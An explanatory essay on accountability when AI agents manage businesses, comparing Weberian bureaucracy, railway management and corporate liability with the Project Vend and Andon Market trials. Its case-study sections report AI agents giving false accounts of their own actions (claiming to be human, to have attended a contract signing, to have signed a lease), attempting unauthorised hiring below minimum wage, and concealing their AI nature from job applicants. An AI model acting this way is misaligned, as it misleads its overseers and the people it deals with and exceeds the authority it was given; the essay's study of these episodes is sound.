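# Accountability in AI-run organisations: what bureaucracies and corporations supplied and what changes when AI does the managing

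## What accountability requires, and what an AI-run organisation is

Accountability is a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The forum may be a court, a regulator, a parliament, a board of directors or the person harmed by the conduct. Accountability is harder in large organisations because their decisions affect people who never meet whoever made them. Governments and companies dealt with this, unevenly, through named posts, written files, supervision, hearings for those affected, employees who could refuse an order or report it, directors with legal duties, and corporations that a court could fine. These arrangements were all based on the assumption that humans did the managing.

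In a few small businesses, AI now does some or all of the managing. AI agents (AI systems that plan and act towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction) have run an office shop and a boutique in San Francisco, and the startup behind both expects them to run far larger businesses. Whether the accountability mechanisms of bureaucracies and corporations still work in such a business depends on what accountability requires and which people remain involved.

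### Accountability as a relationship

The definition above is close to the one Mark Bovens gives in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of the European Union's institutions. Critics complained that the EU suffered from "accountability deficits", and Bovens wanted a way to check whether it did. "Accountability" had come to mean little more than good government, so he narrowed it to a specific social relation whose parts an observer could look for one at a time.

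Accountability requires an actor, which can be a person or an organisation, and a specific forum to which the actor answers. A press release to the world at large does not count. The forum need not be the actor's principal, the person on whose behalf the actor works. A court, for example, can call a minister to account without having appointed the minister. The actor must also have a formal or informal obligation to explain and justify what it did. The actor first informs the forum, then the forum asks questions and tests the answers, and finally the forum passes judgment.

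Finally, the actor may face consequences. Scholars have disputed whether this element belongs in the definition, but Bovens keeps it because without it the actor is merely volunteering information. Consequences only have to be possible; they don't have to occur in every case. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman who cannot fine anyone may still get a citizen's money back, and because the term also covers a career ruined on television.

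This definition excludes transparency and control in the broad sense. An agency can publish all its files and still answer to nobody if no forum examines them. An order or a budget limit steers conduct without requiring anyone to justify it. The distinction matters for AI because much of what engineers can offer, such as complete logs or an off switch, is transparency or control. These tools may help a forum a great deal, but the forum still has to ask questions and somebody has to answer them.

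Accountability also differs from causation, moral blame and legal liability, though people often confuse them. Suppose a plumbing firm sends an apprentice to connect a washing machine, the joint fails overnight, and water brings down the ceiling of the flat below. The apprentice's loose joint caused the damage. Moral blame may lie elsewhere, perhaps with the manager who sent a trainee out alone, or with nobody if the part had a hidden flaw. The firm will usually be legally liable as the employer, and in practice its insurer will pay. The firm is accountable if the neighbour can get someone from it to explain what happened, challenge the weak points in the explanation, and impose consequences for a bad answer. The manager might face an hour of hostile questions from the building's owners and be found blameless, yet still have been accountable. If the insurer simply posts a cheque, the firm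 has met its liability without explaining anything. An AI-run firm could likewise go on paying damages long after anyone in it could explain a decision.

Organisations complicate the first element because an outsider often cannot tell who the actor was. Many people each contribute a little to a policy, and they may have left before it goes wrong, so it is hard to hold any of them responsible. This is the problem of many hands. Bovens lists four ways round it. A forum can hold the organisation to account, as courts do with companies. It can blame the head for everyone's conduct. It can pick any member to answer for the whole, which is quick and usually unjust, or it can judge each official on their own contribution. The last three need people, and so does the first once the forum asks questions, because someone has to answer them.

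### Three degrees of machine management

Machines can take over management to very different extents. The algorithmic manager, at the mild end, is software that assigns work to people and monitors, rates, pays or dismisses them, as on delivery platforms. The firm using it is still an ordinary one, with executives who chose the system and set its targets. A courier with a grievance can take it to the company, even if nobody there can explain how the software rated them.

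The next kind is the human firm in which people still own the business and hold the senior titles, but AI does most of the work and makes most of the decisions. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Lukas Petersson, co-founder of the startup Andon Labs, described something like this to a conference of chief operating officers. Petersson expects executives to remain but doubts that a future operating officer will have "that many colleagues". Losing those colleagues matters more for accountability than keeping the executive, because they knew what the firm was doing and told the people at the top.

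At the far end, an AI agent holds the manager's job. The law does not generally provide for this. A draft Delaware bill would let an AI agent serve as a company's legal manager, but no legislator had introduced it when Quinn (2026) described it in November in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. The term "AI-run organisation" covers both the thinly staffed human firm and the firm with an AI manager, because AI agents make the day-to-day decisions in both.

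### Project Vend and Andon Market

The best-documented trials of an AI in the manager's job come from Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by giving them real businesses. In early 2025 it worked on Project Vend with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A copy of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a payment tablet. Willison's *Project Vend* reproduces part of its instructions, including the sentence "You are the owner of a vending machine." Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and replied to customers, but it owned nothing. Andon Labs employees filled the refrigerator and, without Claudius knowing, also played the part of the wholesaler.

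The shop lost money. By Anthropic's account, Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss, directed customers to a payment account that did not exist, and announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. For two days it also claimed to be human. It promised to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer, and said it had attended a contract signing at the home address of the family in *The Simpsons*. This episode was a failure at the first of Bovens's three stages, because a forum that asked Claudius how the contract came about would have received a confident account of something that never happened.

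Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company used newer models and gave Claudius a boss, an AI "CEO" named Seymour Cash. Trading improved, though perhaps not because of the boss. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later date until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans onion futures. Claudius also began negotiating to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and stopped when another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. Cash was poorly placed to supervise Claudius because, as Anthropic notes, the two ran on the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. Anthropic wrote that it had "rediscovered that bureaucracy matters", since it helped more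 to force Claudius to follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

Andon Market, which opened in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district in April 2026, is a larger case. Andon Labs took a three-year lease, gave an agent called Luna a $100,000 budget and a corporate card, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* gives the fullest account of who did what. Luna picked the stock, haggled with suppliers, designed the logo and arranged internet service and rubbish collection. It advertised for staff, interviewed around 20 people with its camera off, did not mention that it was an AI unless they asked, and hired two of them. It noticed in security camera stills that one of the two was using a phone during a quiet hour, and it rewrote the staff handbook to tighten the rules. Petersson called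 this dystopian. Luna is therefore an algorithmic manager as well as the head of a shop.

Some of the failures were ordinary incompetence. Luna scheduled no staff for opening day, according to SFist (2026), and tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan. Its claim to NBC News that its work included signing the lease is more relevant to accountability. A human had signed the lease, because the landlord's paperwork required an ink signature and a notary. Humans had also opened the bank account and continued to approve significant purchases.

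In August the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, the event that made it famous. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, a radio report from December 2026, presents the decision as Luna's, but Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, describes humans prompting the decision and carrying it out. The agent had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no contractual action. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended parting ways, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and took the legally effective step of dismissing the worker.

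If the worker had sued, though, the defendant would clearly have been Andon Labs, which legally employs everyone in the shop on guaranteed pay. It has staff who reviewed the dismissal and could explain it, and it has money and a reputation to lose. Luna, however, wrote in *On Running a Real Business*, posted 13 days after the opening, that it owned the outcomes and that if the shop closed, "it's my failure". In Bovens's terms that is only a sentiment, because Luna would face no consequences. The party that signed the lease owes the rent, which The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* puts at $7,500 a month. That is $270,000 over three years, nearly three times Luna's whole budget.

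It is also unclear how much Luna manages. In the same post, it claimed to make dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and listed orders that nobody had approved beforehand. Luna had wrongly claimed to have signed a lease, so this account should be treated with some caution. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) collects less flattering views from September. A reporter for SFGate found $60,000 of the $100,000 left and humans still rubber-stamping decisions, and one of the clerks told *IEEE Spectrum*, "It's almost like I'm running the store". Luna has since moved to a much stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, so its early mistakes are weak evidence of how such agents will perform in future.

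Andon Labs chose to provide the human backing and does not intend it to be permanent. When the shop opened, the company said, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," and added, "For now." *Andon Labs*, its Y Combinator profile, gives the goal as autonomous organisations "without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that such humans provide "a mirage". In September 2026 the company announced Pion, an agent that it says can run any company, and opened a waiting list.

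### The argument

In *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* (2025), Gayan Benedict, a former chief information officer of Australia's central bank, argues that most regulation assumes that a regulator can identify the responsible decision-makers, that the law can compel them to comply, and that enforcement takes place within a defined jurisdiction. Benedict imagines an AI organisation that buys stakes in a dozen firms in a morning and trades illegally on what it learns. Blockchain technology (a shared ledger that no single party controls) keeps its owners anonymous, and the regulator has nobody to question and no headquarters to visit.

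Andon Market passes all three tests easily. It has a named owner with assets within reach of a California court, and the shop has a street address. Much of the trouble in Benedict's scenario comes from hidden ownership, which human fraudsters have achieved without AI. AI management adds a different problem. Even when a firm's owners are perfectly visible, the regulator may find an owner who has no idea why the firm did what it did.

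With that added, the case against AI-run organisations goes roughly as follows:

1. Large-scale coordination became answerable through particular structures, such as offices, files, supervision and directors' duties.
2. Those structures worked through identifiable people, who could explain a decision, face questions about it and lose something over it.
3. AI management removes those people, or keeps them in post and empties their roles.
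4. Nothing yet does the same work in their place.
5. Therefore organisations under AI management will be less answerable than the ones they replace.

The first two premises are historical. They draw on ideas such as the sociologist Max Weber's account of office, and they depend on the structures having worked tolerably well, since otherwise there is little to lose. The third can come true in two ways. In the second, which is harder to see from outside, a firm may keep a full set of directors and managers who approve whatever the agents propose. Andon Market is not yet an example of the third premise, because people there still hold the legal duties and reviewed the most important decision. The fourth is about the present, and new law or better engineering could make it false.

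Critics of the argument reply that the old structures supplied less accountability than people suppose, since human organisations already run on what Bovens calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". They also argue that AI can be made more answerable than people ever were, because its designers can have it record everything it does and, as Benedict proposes, can give regulators a switch to stop it.

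## How bureaucracies made officials answerable

A test of the critics' claim that human organisations were never very answerable has to start with the German sociologist Max Weber, whose description of bureaucracy most later writers use. It comes from his chapter on bureaucracy in *Economy and Society*, which his widow Marianne published in 1921–22. Weber wanted to explain why trained officials with fixed duties had displaced feudal lords and local notables, not how officials were held accountable. His answer was that trained officials were quicker, more precise and often cheaper. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) explains that he was describing an "ideal type", a model that sets out the features of a thing in their pure form. Weber warned that real administrations are almost always mixtures. His list of features therefore doesn't prove that any actual ministry worked this way,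 but it does show what a forum could use to hold officials to account when those features were present.

### What each feature of office contributes

In a bureaucracy, rules fix what each office must do, which orders its holder may give and what force the holder may use to back them. Because each office's jurisdiction is fixed, a forum can identify the actor who must answer to it. If a tax inspector seizes a farmer's cattle, the farmer can find out whose job it was to collect the tax and whether that job included seizing cattle. Under a king who assigns tasks to favourites as the need arises, there may be no answer to either question.

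The offices form a hierarchy in which higher offices supervise lower ones, and people subject to a decision can appeal to the next office up by a set procedure. Weber adds that a superior may not simply take over a subordinate's work, and that somebody new must fill a vacant post. The inspector therefore remains answerable for the seizure, and the superior for supervising the inspector.

Officials also keep files, and they preserve documents "in their original or draft form". The farmer learns only the office's decision from the final letter, but an earlier draft may show that a junior official advised against the seizure and that somebody overruled the advice. The file also remains after the inspector retires.

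General rules give the forum a standard to judge by. Weber held that an agency with power to regulate a subject must do so through general rules and may not hand out commands and favours case by case. The farmer can therefore complain that a neighbour with the same debt kept his cattle. Weber also held that "a system of rationally debatable 'reasons'" stands behind every bureaucratic act, because the official has either applied a rule or weighed means against ends. A lord who granted a favour out of affection, by contrast, owed nobody a reason. Weber's idea is very close to the duty to explain and justify in Bovens's definition of accountability.

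An official who spent years qualifying, draws a salary, hopes for promotion and is counting on a pension has a lot to lose from a bad report. Security of tenure complicates this, because it protects officials who should be dismissed as well as those who apply the rules against a powerful person's wishes. In the Germany of Weber's day, an administrator could lose his post far more easily than a judge could.

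Bureaucracies separate the office from its holder's property. An official on a fixed salary handles money that belongs to the state, so an auditor can count it. Where this separation was missing, rulers short of money sold offices outright, or let an official collect a district's taxes, hand over an agreed sum and keep the rest. Such an official had nothing to explain once the ruler had the money, however much he had taken from the district. England and France were still selling some posts, including army commissions, well into the nineteenth century.

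### The same devices on the railways

Weber thought all this applied to business as much as to government, and he called the largest capitalist firms "unequalled models of strict bureaucratic organization". Railways in the United States had a pressing reason to organise this way, because their trains kept colliding. On 5 October 1841, a day after the Western Railroad completed its line across Massachusetts, two of its passenger trains met head-on, killing two people and injuring seventeen. The company responded with a "Report on Avoiding Collisions and Governing the Employees". The company split the line into divisions, set out who was responsible for trains, track and engines in each, and required regular reports to headquarters. The business historian Alfred Chandler, in *The Railroads* (1965), traced the basic plan of the modern American corporation to railway managers solving problems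 of this kind.

Daniel McCallum, superintendent of the New York and Erie Railroad, had hundreds of miles of line to run in the 1850s. He set out his principles in reports to the company's stockholders:

1. Divide responsibilities properly.
2. Give each person enough power to carry out their share.
3. Have some means of knowing whether they did.
4. Require prompt reports of every failure.
5. Gather the information through daily reports and checks that do not undermine officers' standing with their own staff.
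6. Arrange the whole so that the general superintendent can spot an error at once and identify who made it.

Organisations most often neglect the second principle. A station agent who takes the blame for late trains but has no power to hold one can explain little about the delays and can't correct them. McCallum acted on the principle by giving day-to-day authority over scheduling to the divisional superintendents, who had the best operating data, according to the consulting firm McKinsey's description of his organisation chart.

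Such a system depended on written records. McCallum wanted the head of operations to have "a complete daily history of details in all their minutiae". JoAnne Yates's *Control through Communication* traces how written orders and reports took over from word of mouth at the Illinois Central Railroad, the manufacturer Scovill and the chemical company Du Pont.

Kimberly Kracman, in *Imperial Origins of the Large Corporation* (2025), argues that the US Army already had the methods that Chandler believed the railway managers of the 1850s had worked out for themselves. From 1817 John C. Calhoun, the secretary of war, based the head of each supply and engineering bureau in Washington and made that officer responsible for everyone below. The Army's printed regulations of 1821 included forms for monthly, quarterly and yearly returns. They made quartermasters along a supply route responsible for the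 goods passing through their stations, and barred officers from any personal financial interest in Army business. The Army therefore had the hierarchy, files and separation of property that Weber described in a book published a hundred years later.

Kracman's evidence of Army influence is strong for the early railroads. In 1828 the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad adopted engineering rules that an Army captain had partly copied from the Army's own, and George Whistler, who drew up the Western Railroad's reforms, was a former Army engineer. The evidence is weaker for McCallum, who had no obvious military experience, so Kracman has to rely on the resemblance between McCallum's principles and Calhoun's.

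The origins of these methods matter because they affected who had to answer to whom. An officer in Florida had to account to Washington for his stores every quarter. The Army was then fighting long wars to take the land of the Creek and Seminole nations, who had no return or form through which they could be heard. McCallum's six principles also lack Weber's appeal from below. They all concern what the general superintendent could find out about everybody else.

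### One order, from the siding to the inquiry

Suppose a divisional superintendent on a single-track railway orders a freight train to wait in a siding until an express has passed. A clerk writes out the order, keeps a copy and has the conductor sign for it. The freight train leaves early and hits the express. By evening the general superintendent at headquarters can compare the clerk's copy with the station agent's record of times and the conductor's report. If the order was clear, the conductor must explain why the train moved. If it named the wrong siding, the divisional superintendent must explain the mistake. If crews had been leaving that siding early for months and nobody had stopped them, the problem started with whoever was supposed to be checking, possibly including the general superintendent.

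The last step has to take place outside the company, because everyone involved so far works for the railway and has a motive to find the fault further down. Congress provided an outside forum with the Accident Reports Act of 1910. The Interstate Commerce Commission's *Investigation No. 2659* (1943), conducted under that Act, covers a collision between a freight train and an express-mail train near Council Bluffs, Iowa, in October 1942, which injured eleven people. The commission found that an automatic train-control system had failed to work as intended. It also found "operating rules not being enforced and obeyed". An internal inquiry might well have stopped at the crew's failure to obey the rules and left out management's failure to enforce them.

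That forum arrived almost seventy years after the Western's report, and the railways' internal controls had not made up for its absence. Schwantes, in *Can All Be As Safe By Any Other System?*, finds that collisions were still common after the Civil War and that many managers fought public calls for reform, defending their methods as cheaper and more flexible than foreign ones. When around 30 people died in a collision at Revere, Massachusetts, in 1871, the state had a board of railway commissioners who could investigate and publish but had little power to compel. One of them, Charles Francis Adams, later wrote that the disaster was "not an accident at all", in a passage reprinted in US Deadly Events' *1871 — Aug 26, Trains Collide, Eastern RR of Mass., Revere Station*. He blamed the way the company ran its trains. The charts and daily reports had let managers find out who had erred but gave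 them no reason to pay for a safer railway.

### Too many hands

Responsibility is easier to assign for a train collision, where often a single train moved against a single order, than for a government policy. The political theorist Dennis Thompson had such policies in mind when he named the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Each of Bovens's four ways around the problem has a serious weakness.

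When a forum holds the whole organisation accountable, it doesn't have to work out who did what, and the organisation is usually best placed to pay compensation and change its procedures. The law makes this straightforward for companies by treating a corporation as a person that can be sued. But Thompson, in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), observes that the organisation's members still suffer any penalty. If nobody investigates further, the official who caused the harm and the colleague who argued against it end up in the same position.

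Holding the head responsible fits Weber's hierarchy and quickly identifies someone to blame, but the head of a large ministry cannot know most of what goes on in it. Everybody understands this, so a minister can "take responsibility" and carry on as before. Thompson excuses heads less readily. For Thompson, an oil executive can be to blame without having foreseen that a particular crew would skip a particular check, because any competent executive knows that crews under pressure to finish quickly tend to cut corners.

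In an agency of thousands, making every member answer for the whole makes a mailroom clerk as answerable as the director, though it might suit a committee of five who decide everything together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* sets out the standard objection, that shared blame is unjust to members who did not cause the harm. It is also ineffective, because nobody in particular has to put things right.

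Judging each person by their own contribution is the fairest of the four, and Thompson chooses it. The forum asks whether the official's act or omission was a cause of the outcome, and whether the official acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Officials often reply that if they hadn't done it, somebody else would have. Thompson answers that this excuse would work for every official, leaving no one responsible, so he adjusts the test for cause. If two inspectors each approve an unsafe oil well and one approval is enough, neither approval is necessary. To judge either inspector under the adjusted test, the forum sets the other's approval aside and asks whether the well would then have needed this inspector's. It would, so both approvals count as causes.

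This lets the forum assign much of the blame, though it is slow and needs good records. Thompson concedes that in the worst cases, such as a financial crisis, every official's share of the blame added together still looks small beside the damage. Braham and van Hees, in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), disagree. They think that claims of a shortfall in individual responsibility are "too quick" and come mainly from the method of analysis. Even if they are right, assigning blame remains difficult in practice, because a real inquiry has limited time and must deal with officials who have lawyers.

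Politics can also keep an inquiry from judging individuals. Congress asked the 9/11 Commission, whose ten members came from both parties, to find out why the government had failed to prevent the attacks of September 2001. The commission interviewed hundreds of people, read thousands of documents, some of them top secret, and published a 567-page report that declined to blame any individual. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of "bad actors" would have broken the commission apart. The commission had more information than almost any other inquiry and could judge agencies and recommend reforms, but politics kept it from judging the people who had made the key decisions.

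Thompson proposes making named people responsible for the organisation's design. They would watch for faulty procedures and either fix them or recommend changes. If a known fault later caused a disaster, the forum would know whom to call to account. These overseers must be independent of the people they watch but also know the organisation intimately. Thompson admits that these requirements conflict, since much of the best information comes from friends inside the organisation. He also acknowledges that the proposal involves more people, though their duties are clearer.

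### Rule by nobody

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt, by contrast, described bureaucracy in *On Violence* (1970) as rule through a tangle of offices in which nobody can be held responsible, and called it "rule by Nobody". She argued that if tyranny means government that need not account for itself, bureaucracy is the worst tyranny, because a tyrant is at least a person one can confront.

"Rule by nobody" goes too far as a general description. The farmer with the seized cattle and the conductor of the freight train were both dealing with named people. Arendt herself had watched a court hold an individual official responsible, at the 1961 trial in Jerusalem of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the Nazi death camps. Eichmann's defence was much like Weber's description of the ordinary official as "only a small cog in a ceaselessly moving mechanism". Arendt replied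 in her book on the trial that a courtroom turns cogs back into human beings. Rule by nobody is better understood as what happens when there is no such forum to judge officials, and Eichmann came before one only after his government had been defeated and he had been kidnapped.

Dan Davies, a former bank analyst, describes a more everyday version of the problem in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). He calls an arrangement an "accountability sink" when nobody can trace a decision to a person able to change it. In his best-known example, from April 1999, the Dutch airline KLM was carrying 440 squirrels from Beijing to a buyer in Athens, and they arrived at Schiphol airport, near Amsterdam, without the right import papers. The Dutch agriculture ministry told KLM to send them back or destroy them. KLM could not send them back, so its staff put them, alive, through an industrial shredder. After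 a public outcry, the airline apologised and called the order unethical.

Nearly all of Weber's features were in place. The ministry had jurisdiction over animal imports and a general rule about papers, its officials applied the rule, and the airline's staff carried out a lawful order. Few people were involved, so Thompson's problem of many hands did not really apply either. But the cargo workers had no way to tell someone with power over the rule that it was producing a grotesque result. Weber had noticed this weakness. He remarks that bureaucracy makes it harder to handle each case in the way that suits it best, but says the subject does not belong in his discussion. A requirement that one named official hear from the staff who would destroy these particular animals, and then sign for their destruction, might well have saved them.

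Davies thinks some accountability sinks are deliberate. A fixed policy lets an airline turn away a stranded passenger through a gate agent who cannot help. This spares the agent an argument and keeps the complaint from reaching managers. Similar arrangements can do far more harm in government, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, where an automated system raised unlawful debts against people who had claimed welfare. An accountability sink may have complete files, but it works by keeping complaints from anyone who could act on them.

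### Answerable to whom

On this record, bureaucracy made officials quite answerable to their superiors and much less so to anybody else. Its files and clearly defined duties also work equally well for whoever is in charge. Weber observed that an occupying army needs to replace only the senior officials and the rest will carry on as usual, and that Bismarck, the German chancellor, was surprised to find his colleagues carrying on as usual after he resigned.

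Even the people at the top could not assume that officials would obey them. Weber compares the political master facing trained officials to a "dilettante" facing an expert. When Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees abolishing serfdom, his officials treated them as an amateur's passing ideas and let them lapse. Officials also protect their advantage through secrecy. They try to stop outsiders from seeing the same files that make them answerable to their superiors. Weber thought that they defended the "office secret" fanatically, well beyond what diplomacy or defence could justify, and that they preferred a poorly informed and therefore powerless parliament.

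Weber's comparison of two kinds of king suggests that holding officials answerable depended on having information they did not control. He argued that a constitutional monarch often has more influence over the administration than an absolute monarch, who looks stronger but depends on his officials for everything he knows. The constitutional monarch can learn things his officials would not have told him, because criticism of the administration is at least partly public. Similarly, the Interstate Commerce Commission could look past the railway crew to management because it had its own investigators and statutory authority.

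Bureaucracy therefore held officials to account when several conditions were met. The records had to be true, which nobody can assume. The British Post Office, for example, prosecuted its own branch managers using faulty figures from its Horizon computer system. The outside forum needed the power to obtain the records and enough expertise to understand them. The person it called to account had to have had real authority over the decision, and something to lose. People affected by the decision needed a way to reach someone who could change the result. The critics are right about the many organisations that lacked at least one of these conditions.

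Weber expected private firms to be harder to hold to account than ministries. He wrote that a company's secrets are safer in its books than a ministry's are in its files. He also thought managers understand their trade better than the officials who try to regulate it, because managers' mistakes can ruin the business, while an official who gets a statistic wrong loses nothing directly.

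## How corporations gave the law someone to hold liable

People harmed by a company can often hold it liable without learning its secrets, even if Weber was right that companies guard theirs better than ministries do. For example, a neighbour whose ceiling came down after a plumbing firm's visit can sue the firm without finding out which apprentice fitted the joint or who sent him.

### A person separate from its owners

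Legal personality is the capacity of an entity such as a corporation to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Most British businesses in the early nineteenth century lacked it. Anyone suing a large partnership might have to name every partner, and each partner was liable for all of its debts. An Act of 1844 let companies acquire legal personality by registering. The Limited Liability Act of 1855 then let the owners of a registered company with at least 25 members risk only what they had agreed to pay for their shares. The company had to put "Limited" in its name to warn anyone dealing with it. In 1856 Parliament lowered the minimum to seven members.

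The case of Aron Salomon, a boot manufacturer in Whitechapel, tested how far this protection went. In 1892 he sold his business to a company in which he held 20,001 of the 20,007 shares, and his wife, a daughter and four sons held one each. He took part of the price in debentures, which were secured loans that the company had to repay before its ordinary debts. Strikes and a slump in the boot trade soon ruined the company, which owed its unsecured creditors £7,733 and had nothing left for them. Two courts decided that the company was a device for trading at the creditors' risk, and held Salomon liable for its debts.

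Salomon appealed to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, and won. In *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd* (1897), the judges held that the company had the seven shareholders the statute required, and that the statute did not require them to be independent of each other or to own more than one share each. In Lord Macnaghten's words, the company was "a different person altogether from the subscribers". The company owed its creditors the money, and they could have a court wind it up, but its owner owed them nothing.

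Lord Herschell thought this fair because nobody has to trust a limited company, and anyone considering it can first check the public register to see how much capital the company has and who holds the shares. That is a reasonable answer to a leather merchant deciding whether to sell Salomon hides on credit, but not to the neighbour under the leaking washing machine, who never chose to deal with the plumbers. In a New York case of 1926, a passenger hurt on a tram line sued the parent company, which owned nearly all of the operator's shares and had almost the same directors and officers. The court refused to make the parent pay.

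Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and hold owners liable, mainly when the owners have used the company for fraud or injustice (Chesterman, *From Slaves to Synths*, 2026). The law professor Robert Thompson examined about 1,600 American decisions in *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991) and found that courts had pierced the veil in about 40% of them. That figure covers only disputes that somebody thought worth taking to judgment, so it is a poor guide to an ordinary creditor's chances. No court in these cases held the shareholders of a publicly traded company liable. Courts also pierced the veil less often for accident victims than for people who had contracts with the company, although only the second group had a chance to check the register.

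### Directors, auditors and shareholders

Salomon managed the company he owned. In the largest companies, ownership and management had separated by 1932, when the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means published *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*. The biggest shareholder in the telephone company AT&T held less than 1% of it. Berle and Means judged that managers controlled 44% of the 200 largest American companies outside finance, because no owner had a large enough stake to challenge them. Like Weber's political master, these shareholders had formal authority over people who knew far more about the business.

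*Theory of the Firm* (1976), by Michael Jensen and William Meckling, analyses the costs of separating ownership from management. A manager who values $10,000 of office furniture at only $4,000 won't buy it if she owns the whole company, because all the money is hers. If she owns a tenth, the furniture costs her only $1,000, so she buys it and the other shareholders pay the remaining $9,000. Economists call her the shareholders' agent, meaning that she acts on their behalf, and call the resulting losses agency costs. Jensen and Meckling included what owners spend on monitoring managers, what managers spend on showing that they can be trusted, and whatever waste remains.

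They also argued that investors expect this and pay less for the shares. A founder who wants a good price therefore has a reason to accept audits and limits on spending, even if no law requires them. But this reason applies only to losses that investors would bear.

Company law also requires the people who run a company to explain their decisions. Managers answer to a board of directors, which can question and dismiss them. The directors owe the company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and attend to its business, and a duty of loyalty, which forbids them to put their own interests ahead of the company's. If directors break either duty, shareholders can sue on the company's behalf, and a court can award damages or take back a dishonest profit.

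In practice, directors have little to fear from the duty of care. American judges generally don't hold directors liable for an honest and informed business decision, however badly it turns out. Since 1986 Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, has also let companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness. The duty of loyalty is stricter, and Delaware courts hold that directors breach this duty if they make no good-faith effort to monitor whether the company obeys the law. Even so, *Outside Director Liability* (Black, Cheffins and Klausner, 2006) found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid anything from their own pockets. Any other payments came from insurers or the companies.

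Managers also account to shareholders every year through financial statements, which an outside auditor checks. An auditor who finds the statements misleading can refuse to approve them, which frightens lenders and investors, and managers who falsify them can go to prison. The British Parliament required audits in 1844 but dropped the requirement in 1856. Most British companies could then have limited liability without an independent audit until 1900, when Parliament restored the requirement for companies generally.

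A director who will never pay damages may still lose the job. Shareholders can vote directors out, and in Britain a simple majority can do so at any time. Shareholders can also sell their shares, and if enough of them do, the share price falls and a buyer may take over the company and replace its management.

All these accounts go to investors. The tram passenger has no vote and no right to question the board, so she has to go to court. Before a court can hold the company liable, the law has to connect the company with something its staff did.

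### How an employee's act becomes the company's

For ordinary civil wrongs, a rule called *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer") makes employers pay for harm that employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work. The rule applies even if the employer did nothing wrong and the employee was disobeying an express order. A plumbing firm is therefore liable for damage caused by a joint its apprentice carelessly left loose, even if a company memo told apprentices to tighten every joint.

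Applying the same rule to crime was controversial because older legal writers had held that a corporation could not commit one. The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909) settled the point in a case about rebates on sugar shipments. For most of the 1904 shipping season, the railway's published rate from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per hundred pounds. Its traffic managers secretly agreed to charge one Detroit dealer 18 cents to stop him from shipping by boat. The railway collected the full rate and refunded the difference through the sugar refiners' agent.

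Such refunds were a crime under the Elkins Act of 1903. The railways had sponsored this law, according to vLex's *Elkins Act 32 Stat. 847 (1903)*. The Act abolished imprisonment for the offence, quadrupled the fine and made the company liable to pay it. The trial court fined the assistant traffic manager, Fred Pomeroy, $6,000 and the railway $108,000.

The railway objected that the fine punished innocent shareholders, who had never authorised a crime. The justices replied that earlier laws against rebates had failed because they punished only individuals, while the company kept the business that the rebates brought in. They extended the civil rule "only a step farther". If a company lets its managers set rates, a court may treat the managers' acts, knowledge and intentions in setting them as the company's own.

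To convict the railway, the prosecutor had to find a person, prove what that person did and meant, and show that he was doing the job the company had given him. The proof of intention came from human behaviour, because people who hide what they are doing usually know that it is wrong. The trial judge told the jurors that they could consider a letter headed "private and confidential", the railway staff's roundabout way of making the payments, the destruction of the original claims and the disappearance of an account book.

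Brandon Garrett (2015) explains in *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* that, under federal law, prosecutors can convict a company if and only if an employee committed a crime. The company has no separate mind for a jury to examine. If pricing software had offered the Detroit dealer his discount without anyone knowing, the jury would have had evidence of an illegal refund but no person's intention to attribute to the railway.

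Some areas of law depend less on finding a person at fault. Certain regulatory offences, including many involving pollution, require no proof of intention. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that a jury could add together what several employees of the Bank of New England knew, even if none of them knew enough alone. This ruling helps with the problem of many hands, but it still requires employees who knew something.

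English law, by contrast, required the fault to lie with somebody senior. In 1971 the House of Lords cleared the supermarket chain Tesco over a misleading price because the store manager at fault was too junior to count as the company's "directing mind". This made large companies harder to convict than small ones, since the directors of a large company are rarely involved in the offence. Parliament partly corrected this in 2023 by letting courts attribute senior managers' economic crimes to the company.

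Chesterman argues that companies differ from AI systems because people can ultimately trace a company's decisions to human beings. The record of criminal enforcement suggests that prosecutors often fail to do so.

### Who gets charged

American prosecutors settle many of their largest corporate cases without a conviction. In a deferred prosecution agreement, the company admits the facts, pays a penalty and promises reforms, and prosecutors later drop the charge if it keeps its promises. In a non-prosecution agreement, they never file a charge. Garrett (2023) told the US Senate in *Cleaning Up the C-Suite* that deferred prosecution agreements grew out of a 1974 law meant partly to help first-time and juvenile offenders. Judges have little say over the terms.

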